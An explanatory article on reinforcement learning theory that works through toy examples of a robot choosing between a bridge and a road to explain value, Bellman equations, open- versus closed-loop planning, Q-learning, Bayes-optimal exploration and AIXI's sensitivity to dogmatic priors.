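# The optimal agent in an unknown environment, and the world model that stands in for it

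## Agents, environments, rewards and value

An optimal agent earns as much reward, on average and over the long run, as its environment allows. The actions that achieve this depend on how the environment behaves, which an agent seldom knows. Many agents therefore learn to predict what follows each action and plan with this predictor, called a world model, in place of the real environment. Researchers have used proofs, conceptual arguments and experiments to study how close to optimal such an agent can come, and whether a capable agent needs a world model at all.

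Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that goal-directed agents must acquire a world model to be flexible beyond a certain degree. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, argue on conceptual grounds that the proper purpose of such a model is to simulate every possibility an agent could act on. But in the experiments in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents given a world model to consult hesitated, over-analysed and misread the simulations. All this work uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a system can learn to act from rewards, and one small example can introduce most of them.

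### A robot, a bridge and a road

A robot has to reach a goal on the far side of a river. It can cross by a bridge, which takes one step and holds with probability p, or go round by a road, which takes two steps and always works. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if the bridge fails and drops it in the water.

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, here the robot's controller. The environment (μ) is everything the agent acts on. At each step, the agent is in a situation, called a state (s), and chooses an option, called an action (a). The environment then returns a new state and a reward. The four states that matter in the example are at the start, halfway along the road, at the goal, and in the river. The trip ends at the goal or in the river, and nothing after that earns any reward. Steps are stages of decision and need not take equal amounts of time. An action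 can be as small as setting a motor's voltage or as large as choosing a route.

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment at the limit of what the agent can change at will. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, though they are part of its body. So does whatever computes the reward, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it. The line doesn't depend on what the agent knows, since an agent can understand its environment fully and still find the task hard, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

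For every state and action, the environment has some probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities are the true dynamics, with the symbol p_μ(s′ | s, a): the probability that state s′ comes next, given state s and action a. For the robot, the whole list is short:

- p_μ(goal | start, bridge) = p
- p_μ(river | start, bridge) = 1 − p
- p_μ(halfway | start, road) = 1
- p_μ(goal | halfway, onward) = 1

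Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a probability like p can mean two things. The environment may itself behave randomly, or it may be deterministic while the agent has only partial information about it. In the true dynamics, p describes the bridge itself, so over many crossings a fraction p would succeed, whatever the robot believes.

A policy (π) is the agent's rule for choosing its next action. It can specify a single action or give a probability for each, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Always taking the bridge is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to take it.

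### What the state has to contain

In the dynamics listed above, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property. An environment with this property, together with its actions and rewards, is a Markov decision process.

Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement on the description of the state rather than a claim about the world. If each crossing loosens a plank, two robots at the same spot could face different odds, so "at the start" would leave out information needed for prediction. Adding the number of past crossings to the state restores the Markov property.

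The repair always works in principle, because the state can be enlarged until it contains the entire past, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*. Hutter uses complete histories as states, so the theory needs no Markov assumption about the environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, adopt the same set-up, in which both the policy and the environment may depend on everything that has happened so far. With complete histories as states, no state occurs twice in the agent's lifetime, so the agent cannot learn about a state by returning to it and has to generalise from similar histories.

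So far the robot has known where it is, but real agents often don't know what state they are in. They receive an observation (o), such as a camera image or a sensor reading, which may be noisy and may fit several states. In Murphy's example, a picture of a door could come from many places in a building, and the right action might be different in each. An agent that maps its latest observation straight to an action must do the same thing everywhere that looks the same. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, call this "hardly a promising approach".

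They give the agent a memory in the form of a belief state, which is its internal estimate of the state of the world, formed from its observations. In their version, the estimate assigns a probability to every possible state. The agent needs these probabilities, rather than just the most likely state, because when it is lost it may need to stop and read a map, and it can only tell that it is lost if it keeps track of its uncertainty.

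They illustrate this with four cells in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west, but the agent stays put if it would hit a wall. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal cells. It tries to move east twice and does not see the goal either time.

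| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent computes each row from the one above in two stages. First it works out where the move could have taken it. Cell 4, for instance, gets 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.3, from the case where the agent was already there and bumped into the wall. Then it rules out the goal, which it would have noticed reaching, and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. They added up to 0.667 before rescaling, so cell 4 ends up with 0.3 / 0.667 = 0.45. After the second move the agent is fairly sure that it is at the far end.

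The calculation used 0.9 and 0.1, the true dynamics of that world. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model. An agent without one plans badly and may also be wrong about where it is. Even with one, computing exact belief states is infeasible in all but small problems, and Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable". For this reason, more recent work uses the term "belief state" loosely. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a belief state is whatever estimate the agent infers from its observations, and a language model writes it out in words.

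### Reward and discounting

A reward, r(s), is a number that measures how well a state s reached by the agent serves the goal. For the robot, r(goal) = 1 and every other state has reward 0. Nonzero rewards can be frequent, like points in a video game, or rare, as when the goal is to cure a disease. Xing and colleagues expect that they will often be rare.

Sutton and Barto use the term "reward hypothesis" for the view that one number per step can express a goal, and they concede that the framework may not suit every decision problem. The designer also has to choose rewards that match the goal. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Below, optimal behaviour means behaviour that is optimal for the given reward, whether or not that reward is well chosen.

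Rewards that come later usually count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The robot's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten.

Discounting favours reaching a reward sooner, though often only slightly. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting can also be read as a chance of stopping, with no impatience involved. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that the discounted sum equals the plain sum an agent would expect if the run had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. The 0.81 is then the chance that the robot is still running after two steps.

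The more technical purpose of discounting is to keep totals finite. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step for ever, starting now, has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Xing and colleagues allow any discount weights that shrink to zero over time, but that condition is too weak to guarantee a finite total. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, and so would the total for a steady reward of 1. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) require the weights to have a finite sum, as powers of γ do, because otherwise a policy's value might not exist.

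The discount factor γ also determines how far ahead an agent has to look. Kim and Lee define an effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry no more than some small share of the total weight. After H steps, that share is γ^H. For a share of 1 per cent, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from 44 steps to 459. Kim and Lee also multiply every total by 1 − γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1 when the rewards do. Other authors omit this factor, so anyone comparing numerical bounds from different papers has to check which scale each paper uses.

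### Trajectories and value

A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses this word only for runs in the real environment and uses "rollout" for a sequence that a world model simulates.

How likely is a given trajectory? The agent makes a choice, the environment responds, the agent chooses again, and the probabilities multiply. From a starting state s₀:

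P(a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …) = π(a₀ | s₀) × p_μ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p_μ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factors alternate between those with π, which belong to the agent, and those with p_μ, which belong to the environment. The agent can change only the π factors, by changing its policy.

The value (V) of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average, where each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability:

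V_{π,μ}(s₀) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

The E stands for that weighted average, or expectation. V has two subscripts because a policy's value depends on the environment.

Suppose that the robot takes the bridge with probability q and the road otherwise. Three trajectories are possible.

| Trajectory | Agent's factors | Environment's factors | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, goal | q | p | 0.9 |
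| Bridge, river | q | 1 − p | 0 |
| Road, halfway, goal | 1 − q | 1 | 0.81 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives the policy's value, 0.9pq + 0.81(1 − q). Always taking the bridge (q = 1) therefore has a value of **0.9p**, and always taking the road (q = 0) has a value of **0.81**. If the bridge holds half the time (p = 0.5), always taking it has a value of 0.45.

Three trajectories are easy to list, but in most problems their number grows very quickly as the runs get longer, so it is better to work backwards. The value of a state is its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, which is called the Bellman equation. The goal has value 1, so the halfway point, one step away, has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The start has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a robot that takes the road, and 0.9 × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0) = 0.9p for one that takes the bridge, as before.

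Discounting conventions differ. Sutton and Barto do not discount the reward that arrives with the next state, so they multiply a reward k steps away by γ^(k−1). Under their convention, the bridge would be worth p and the road 0.9. Both values are larger by the same factor, so the comparison between the two routes is the same for every p.

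## The optimal policy, and why it depends on the true dynamics

The bridge is worth 0.9p and the road 0.81, so the robot does best to take whichever route is worth more. The definition of an optimal policy extends this comparison to every policy an agent could follow. In an environment μ, the optimal policy is

π*_μ = argmax_π V_{π,μ}

where "argmax" picks out the policy π with the largest value. Murphy requires that policy to do at least as well as any other from every state, and not only from the start. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, some policy always achieves this without using any randomness. Several policies can tie, but they then have the same value, V*.

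Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) defined an agent of this kind, AIμ, which knows μ and maximises the expected sum of undiscounted rewards over a fixed lifespan. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) replaced the lifespan with discount weights that have a finite sum. Xing and colleagues (2025) restated the definition with states in place of complete histories, and *SIMURA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used it as the starting point for a web-browsing agent. Hutter calls the idea "the essence of sequential decision theory" and traces it to work of the 1940s and 1950s.

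AIμ is optimal by construction, because it is defined as the policy with the highest value. Since it maximises a sum of rewards, it also takes into account rewards that come after the next one. Hutter's example is an agent that plays one game of chess after another, makes one move per step, and gets a reward of 1 for each win. If it maximised only the next reward, it would have no reason to choose one move over another until the game was almost over.

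### The Bellman equation

An agent can rarely find the optimal policy by comparing every possible policy. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^30. The Bellman equation gives the value of a fixed policy, and adding a choice of action to it lets the agent make one decision per state instead of comparing whole policies.

Let V*(s) be the value of state s under the optimal policy. If action a leads to state s′, the most the agent can expect from there is V*(s′), and it is free to continue differently from each s′. So the best total for action a uses the average of V*(s′) over the possible next states, and the best action gives

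V*(s) = r(s) + γ max_a Σ_{s′} p_μ(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

At the end of a trip, V*(s) is just r(s). For the robot, V*(halfway) is 0.9, so V*(start) is 0.9 times the larger of p and 0.9.

V* appears on both sides of the equation, so there are two ways to calculate it, depending on whether the agent has a last step. Hutter's agent has one, after which the value is zero, so the calculation can start there and work backwards. Without a last step, the calculation can start from any guess at V*, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Murphy notes that each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the guesses converge on V*. This also shows that the equation has only one solution, because a round would leave any two solutions unchanged and yet shrink the gap between them, which is possible only if the gap is zero.

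Once V* is known, the optimal action needs only one step of lookahead:

π*_μ(s) = argmax_a Σ_{s′} p_μ(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

Always taking the maximising action in the Bellman optimality equation is exactly optimal, however far in the future the rewards lie. The policy's action attains the maximum in every state, so V* also satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for that policy. The only solution to that equation is the policy's own value, which must therefore be V*.

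### Planning several steps ahead

Usually nobody knows V*. An agent can still look several steps ahead and rely on an estimate of value only for what lies beyond, where discounting has made mistakes less important. Xing and colleagues give a rule for this. With the present as step 0 and powers of γ as the discount weights, the agent chooses

argmax over a₀, …, a_{T−1} of Σ_{s₁,…,s_T} [ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + … + γ^{T−1} r(s_{T−1}) + γ^T V_{π,μ}(s_T) ] × p_μ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × p_μ(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

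The actions a₀ to a_{T−1} are the candidates. The product of the p_μ factors is the probability that the environment responds to those actions by passing through the states s₁ to s_T. The square bracket measures goal progress, which consists of the rewards along the way and the value of the final state. SIMURA translates the rule into three abilities that an agent needs, which are proposing actions, predicting their outcomes and evaluating progress. By this account, an agent that acts on its first idea uses only the first ability.

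Xing and colleagues do not specify the policy π in the last term, but the choice of π can affect which action the robot prefers. Suppose the robot could also sit down halfway along the road, and π takes the road and sits down there. Under π, the halfway point is worth 0. A robot that looks one step ahead and uses this value prefers the bridge even at p = 0.1, because 0.09 is greater than 0.

Policy iteration, which Murphy describes, can repair this mistake. It alternates between computing the value of a policy and switching to the best one-step choices under that value. In the first round, the robot switches to the bridge at the start and to walking on at the halfway point, which makes the halfway point worth 0.9. In the second round, the road is worth 0.81 and the bridge 0.09, so the robot switches to the road and has found the optimal policy.

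A more serious problem is that in the printed rule, the agent fixes all its actions before averaging over the states. This is open-loop planning. A chess player would be doing the same by writing down the next ten moves before seeing any of the opponent's replies. In closed-loop planning, the agent chooses each action after seeing the state it has reached. The probability of a trajectory allowed for this, because each action came from π(a | s) and so could depend on the current state.

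Hutter's formula for AIμ is closed-loop. In the notation used here, its choices and averages alternate:

max_{a₀} Σ_{s₁} p_μ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) max_{a₁} Σ_{s₂} p_μ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) …

with the total reward at the end. Hutter insists on this chronological order because each action may depend on what the agent has observed by then. Substituting the Bellman equation into itself gives the same alternation. The two rules agree when T = 1, since there is no later action to adjust. They also agree when the environment is deterministic, or when the same continuation is best in every state the agent might reach. The robot's trip never brings out the difference, because the bridge ends the trip and the road holds no surprises.

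### Two doors and a coin

In a slightly different example, an agent can either enter a hall with two doors or collect a sure payment of 0.7 elsewhere. When it enters the hall, it sees the result of a coin toss. After heads, the left door pays 1 and the right door pays nothing, and after tails the payments are reversed. All payments arrive after the same number of steps, so discounting does not affect the comparison.

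| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, then left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hall, then right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Elsewhere | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hall, then the door that matches the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first three plans are fixed sequences, so an open-loop planner compares just those three and goes elsewhere, although entering the hall is worth 1. The one-step rule correctly chooses to enter, because both states the agent might reach by entering, with heads or tails showing, have a V* of 1, and their average is more than 0.7.

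Replanning after every step would not help in this example, because the agent's first choice is already wrong. Many open-loop planners do replan this way, and the one in SIMURA passes on only the first step of its chosen sequence. The agent would choose the correct door once in the hall, but it never enters because it values the hall at only 0.5 when it makes its first choice. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) makes the same point with a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage.

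They also built a maze in which the problem arises. Five locations form a ring, and either of two of them may be the goal. A cue reveals which one, but then moves the agent to a random location on the ring. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for ending anywhere else on the ring, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. To collect the reward of 1, the agent must also keep a control at its highest setting, where its moves are reliable. After the cue, a fixed list of moves ends at the goal only one time in five, for an average reward of −0.6, so an open-loop planner does better to take the safe exit. An agent that reacts can read the cue, see where it has landed and walk to the goal.

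Nuijten and de Vries compared planners from active inference, a framework that can reward an agent explicitly for gaining information. The planners that combined this reward with closed-loop planning, in which later actions can depend on the state, solved the maze. Those without the reward did not seek out the cue, and those without closed-loop planning failed to use the information to solve the maze reliably.

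Replanning does help in other cases. If the sure payment in the door example were 0.4, an open-loop planner would enter the hall, expecting to earn 0.5. It would then see the coin, replan and earn 1. *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation* (2015) proves in general that replanning at every step does at least as well, on average, as carrying out the best fixed sequence. The theorem does not limit how far replanning can fall short of the closed-loop optimum. With two doors, the replanning agent wrongly takes the sure payment whenever that payment is between 0.5 and 1.

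When the dynamics and the final values are correct, an open-loop planner may undervalue a first action but never overvalues it, because the best average result of a fixed choice can't exceed the average of the best results. An agent that learns the values of action sequences from recorded behaviour can overvalue them. If a locked gate opens one time in a hundred, and the recorded agent walked through only when it opened, then the sequence "try the gate, walk through" succeeds every time it appears in the records, and the agent learns too high a value for it.

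*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) calls unlikely successes of this kind "stochastic shortcuts", and a learner of sequence values can mistake them for good plans. The paper proves that if there are no such shortcuts and the data meet a further condition, an agent comes close to the closed-loop optimum by executing only the first action of each sequence. Both conditions concern the environment and the data, so a designer cannot take them for granted.

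Open-loop planning remains popular because it takes less computation and memory than closed-loop planning. With two actions and two possible outcomes per step, a three-step open-loop plan is one of 8 sequences. A closed-loop plan has to specify an action for each of 7 situations, which makes 128 possible plans, and the number of situations roughly doubles with every further step. An open-loop planner can also keep one set of statistics per step, while a closed-loop planner needs a growing tree. *Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning* (2019) presents a planner that uses this smaller memory requirement, and states that open-loop planning generally converges to suboptimal solutions when outcomes are random.

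### A strong bridge and a weak one

An agent that plans correctly can still choose the wrong action if its probabilities are wrong. For the robot, the bridge is worth more than the road when 0.9p > 0.81, or p > 0.9. The table compares three policies on a strong bridge and a weak one.

| Policy | Value at p = 0.95 | Value at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 0.855 | 0.72 |
| Always take the road | 0.81 | 0.81 |
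| Toss a fair coin | 0.8325 | 0.765 |

No policy is optimal in both columns. Choosing randomly between the two routes is suboptimal in both, whatever the odds, because the expected value is a weighted average of the two routes' values and so is lower than the value of the better route. The robot's body, goal and available actions are the same in both columns, so the optimal policy changes only because the bridge does.

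This is why π*_μ has μ as a subscript. Hutter observes that a policy based on a closer estimate of μ does better in μ and probably does worse in other environments. We need a different definition of "optimal" for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in.

The threshold also depends on the discount factor. In general, the bridge is worth γp and the road γ², so the bridge is better when p > γ. A more patient robot, with γ = 0.99, should take the road even at p = 0.95, because the extra step discounts the reward by only 1%. The dynamics determine the optimal policy only once the rewards and the discount factor are fixed.

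### How much an agent has to know

Xing and colleagues write that an agent must have access to the true state of the world to make optimal decisions by their rule, and that agents seldom have this outside games such as chess and Go. Deng and colleagues add that the agent needs access to the environment itself so that it can try things out. Hutter calls the policy that knows μ in advance "infeasible". These claims are right about what it takes to calculate the optimal policy, but following it can take much less.

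The robot only needs to know whether p is above 0.9, so a robot that believes p = 0.91 acts optimally on a bridge with p = 0.99. A robot that believes p = 0.89 when p is actually 0.91 makes the wrong choice, even though its estimate is more accurate. An agent also doesn't need a plan for every state. Murphy describes algorithms that look for an optimal partial policy, which covers only the states the agent can reach from where it starts.

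An agent can act optimally without a separate estimate of p if it knows Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For the robot, Q*(start, bridge) = 0.9p and Q*(start, road) = 0.81, and it picks the action with the larger value. An agent that knows only V* still needs the dynamics to work out where each action leads.

Q-learning is a method for finding Q* by trial and error. It is model-free, which means that the agent doesn't learn to predict next states. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the agent adjusts its estimate:

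Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r(s) + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η scales the adjustment, and the bracket is the difference between the value computed from the latest step and the old estimate. If s′ ends the trip, its reward replaces the maximum. Each successful crossing of the bridge therefore gives a value of 0.9, and each fall gives 0. If η is 1 on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the estimate is the average of these values. After 93 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate is 0.837, and the robot prefers the bridge.

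Longer routes take more trips to evaluate, because information about a reward moves backwards one state at a time. Murphy illustrates this with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. The first run gives the action next to the reward its correct value of 1. The action one cell further away gets its value of 0.9 in the second run, and the one beyond that gets 0.81 in the third. (Murphy does not discount the reward on arrival, so the numbers start at 1.)

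Such a learner can still hold information about p. In the robot's case, anyone who knew the rewards and γ could estimate p by dividing the bridge's learned value by 0.9. In a larger problem, one action value depends on many probabilities, so different dynamics can produce the same value. An agent that stores only its policy holds even less information, because taking the bridge is optimal for every p above 0.9. So an agent with one fixed goal can be optimal while holding very little information about its environment. The proof by Richens and colleagues that capable agents must contain a world model applies to agents that can pursue many different goals.

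Murphy states that Q-learning's estimates converge to Q* if the agent keeps a separate entry for each state-action pair, tries each pair infinitely often, and reduces the learning rate suitably. The agent does not have to behave optimally while it learns, and it can use records of another system's behaviour. When a neural network replaces the table of entries, learning can diverge. The convergence guarantee never applies when states are complete histories, because no history recurs.

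Learning from experience can also take many crossings and several falls. Suppose p = 0.95. After 76 crossings, the observed success rate still has a standard error of 0.025, half the distance to the threshold, and the robot has fallen into the river about four times. If the bridge then weakens to p = 0.8, it will keep the higher learned value until enough further falls have lowered the estimate. A robot that gets to cross only once can't learn this way.

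## What "optimal" can mean when the environment is unknown

Xing and colleagues describe the optimal agent as the one that best achieves its goals "across all environments", but their formula defines π*_μ for a single environment μ. The two descriptions agree only if one policy is best in every environment, and the example of the strong and weak bridges shows that no policy is.

An agent that doesn't know μ therefore needs a further criterion for weighing success in one environment against failure in another. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why a good criterion is hard to find. An agent that must succeed in a vast range of environments cannot rely on simplifying assumptions such as the Markov property, and without them it is hard to prove that the agent will do well.

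### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This criterion requires no assumption about which environments are likely.

In the class that contains only the strong bridge (p = 0.95) and the weak one (p = 0.8), sitting down halfway along the road is worth 0 in both environments, so it is not Pareto optimal. Tossing a coin to choose between the two routes is Pareto optimal. Always taking the bridge does better than the coin toss when the bridge is strong and worse when it is weak, and always taking the road does the reverse. So a policy can be Pareto optimal in a class even though it is suboptimal in every environment the class contains.

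In larger classes the criterion excludes nothing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which are roughly those that a computer program could simulate. Take any policy π, and suppose that another policy seems to beat it in every environment. At some point the two policies must choose different actions after the same history. A short program can describe an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it does not. π earns more reward in that environment, so the other policy doesn't beat it everywhere. Even sitting down halfway along the road is Pareto optimal in this class, because in some computable environment only that action is rewarded.

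### The best average over possible environments

An agent can also give each possible environment ν a weight w_ν, its degree of belief that ν is the true one. The weighted average of these environments is a mixture, with the symbol ξ. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

V_{π,ξ} = Σ_ν w_ν V_{π,ν}

A policy that maximises this average is Bayes-optimal. If the robot gives equal weight to the bridge being strong and the bridge being weak, then for a single trip the bridge is worth (0.855 + 0.72)/2 = 0.7875. The road is worth 0.81, so the robot should take the road.

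The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the weights with experience. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to what just happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the robot saw five successful crossings in a row, the weight of the strong bridge would rise from 0.5 to 0.70. The probability of another success would then be 0.905, and the robot would prefer the bridge.

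AIXI, the agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, applies this idea to all computable environments at once. Its prior, the initial weight it gives each environment, is based on Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. An environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that needs ten more bits than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI is the optimal policy in the resulting mixture.

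Hutter argued that AIXI solved the problem of the unknown environment "in an optimal way". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state the claim more exactly in *From AGI to ASI*. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same prior, though other agents can earn more in some environments. They treat AIXI as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. The limit is theoretical because AIXI is incomputable and is defined as separate from its environment.

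The same average can serve as a measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to score a policy by

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V_{π,ν}

with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because the test weights environments exactly as AIXI's prior does. A high score does not require an ability to learn, either. Leike and Hutter point out that a computable policy can come as close to AIXI's score as desired by storing AIXI's first k actions in a table, since discounting makes everything after a large enough k nearly worthless.

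### When exploring pays

A Bayes-optimal agent explores when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by getting it. Suppose the robot makes its trip once a day for N days and adds up the daily values without discounting. The bridge is either sound, and always holds, or closed, and the robot gives each possibility probability 1/2. If the robot tries the bridge and finds it closed, it goes home and earns nothing that day.

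Trying the bridge on the first day is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. After that the robot knows which route is better, and each remaining day is worth 0.9 or 0.81 with equal probability, an average of 0.855. The total over N days is 0.45 + 0.855(N − 1), compared with 0.81N for always taking the road. The two are equal at N = 9, so trying the bridge is better when N is 10 or more.

If the robot assigns probability q, instead of one half, to the bridge being sound, trying it is worthwhile when q > 9/(N + 9). With N = 91 days ahead, any probability above 9 per cent is enough.

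The result changes if a closed bridge destroys the robot. Trying the bridge then earns 0.9N with probability q and nothing otherwise, so at even odds its expected value is only 0.45N. The bridge is worth trying only when q > 0.9, however many days remain, because a longer future increases the potential gain and the potential loss in proportion. A closed bridge of this kind is a trap, a part of the environment that the agent can enter but not leave.

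Even without traps, a Bayes-optimal agent may never explore. Suppose that the robot makes the trip every day for ever, discounts each day by 0.99, and loses only a day if the bridge is closed. Trying the bridge now is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.083. A robot that starts with q = 0.05 takes the road every day and never sees anything that could change its belief. If the bridge is sound, the robot forgoes 0.09 a day for ever, although it acts optimally given its beliefs.

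An agent can also explore for a while and then stop. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, though there is an even chance that it will always give 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and values range from 0 to 1.

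At the start, the second action has a 25 per cent chance of already giving a reward. Trying it once is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stick to the first action from then on. If the second action begins to give a reward at step 200, the agent will never discover this.

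Genewein and colleagues regard this as a strength of AIXI. An agent with a built-in bonus for novelty may keep seeking new observations that are useless to it, whereas AIXI explores only where it expects to gain. The weakness is that AIXI's expectations come from its prior until it has gathered evidence, and those expectations can keep it from gathering any.

### A prior that makes any policy optimal

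The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine. For pure prediction, this choice matters little. An interpreter can run a program written in one language in another, so changing the language lengthens the shortest programs by at most a constant, and the number of prediction errors is similarly bounded.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy π, however bad, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow π. The construction below again assumes values between 0 and 1.

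1. Choose the policy π, a small number ε, and any mixture ξ that gives every computable environment some weight.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first deviation onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
3. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a legitimate universal prior, but one in which ν has an enormous head start.
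4. Let the agent follow π. Because ν and ξ make identical predictions along the way, no observation favours either of them. After rescaling, ν keeps the weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ keeps ε/(1 + ε).
5. Compare the agent's options. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so on average it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

As long as the agent expects more than ε from following π, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives ν a weight of 10/11, and deviating is worth at most 0.091. If π is "always take the road", the robot takes the road forever, provided it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Every trip is consistent with its belief that the bridge leads to hell.

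Leike and Hutter show that, in a task that rewards guessing the next bit of a sequence, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. When intelligence is measured under an ordinary prior, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores close to the maximum under some prior. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

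The construction works on other Bayesian agents if their priors can give enough weight to environments like ν. It fails when the agent maximizes only the next reward, because a later punishment doesn't affect its choice. It also fails in Markov decision processes where the agent can always get from any state to any other, since these contain no hell. The Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal in the long run in these processes if the agent's horizon grows without limit.

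### What defenders of AIXI reply

One reply is that nobody would choose such a prior. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's preference for simple environments follows from first principles of algorithmic information theory, so it is not arbitrary. They add that researchers often regard the choice of universal machine as irrelevant in the limit, because one machine can run another's programs using an interpreter of fixed length. But Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice.

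The dogmatic machine would often count as natural if natural machines were defined as those that can simulate one another with short interpreters. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, it can simulate the ordinary machine with an interpreter of log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. The interpreter's length in the other direction depends mainly on how long a program π needs, and "do nothing" needs a very short one. The test would also require someone to choose a reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt to avoid this choice, in which Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over all machines and found that none exists.

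Genewein and colleagues suggest a practical remedy: training an approximately universal predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This could help particularly against dogmatic beliefs, which persist because the agent never sees what happens after a deviation. Records of other agents deviating without harm would be evidence against these beliefs, but the agent could still believe that only it would be punished for deviating.

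Another reply is that AIXI's dependence on its prior is not a defect. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly and remains ignorant only about actions it doesn't take. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent may reasonably decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. This is a fair defence of AIXI as an account of rational action under a given set of beliefs, but it does not show that AIXI will do well in the true environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a case in which AIXI never comes to act optimally.

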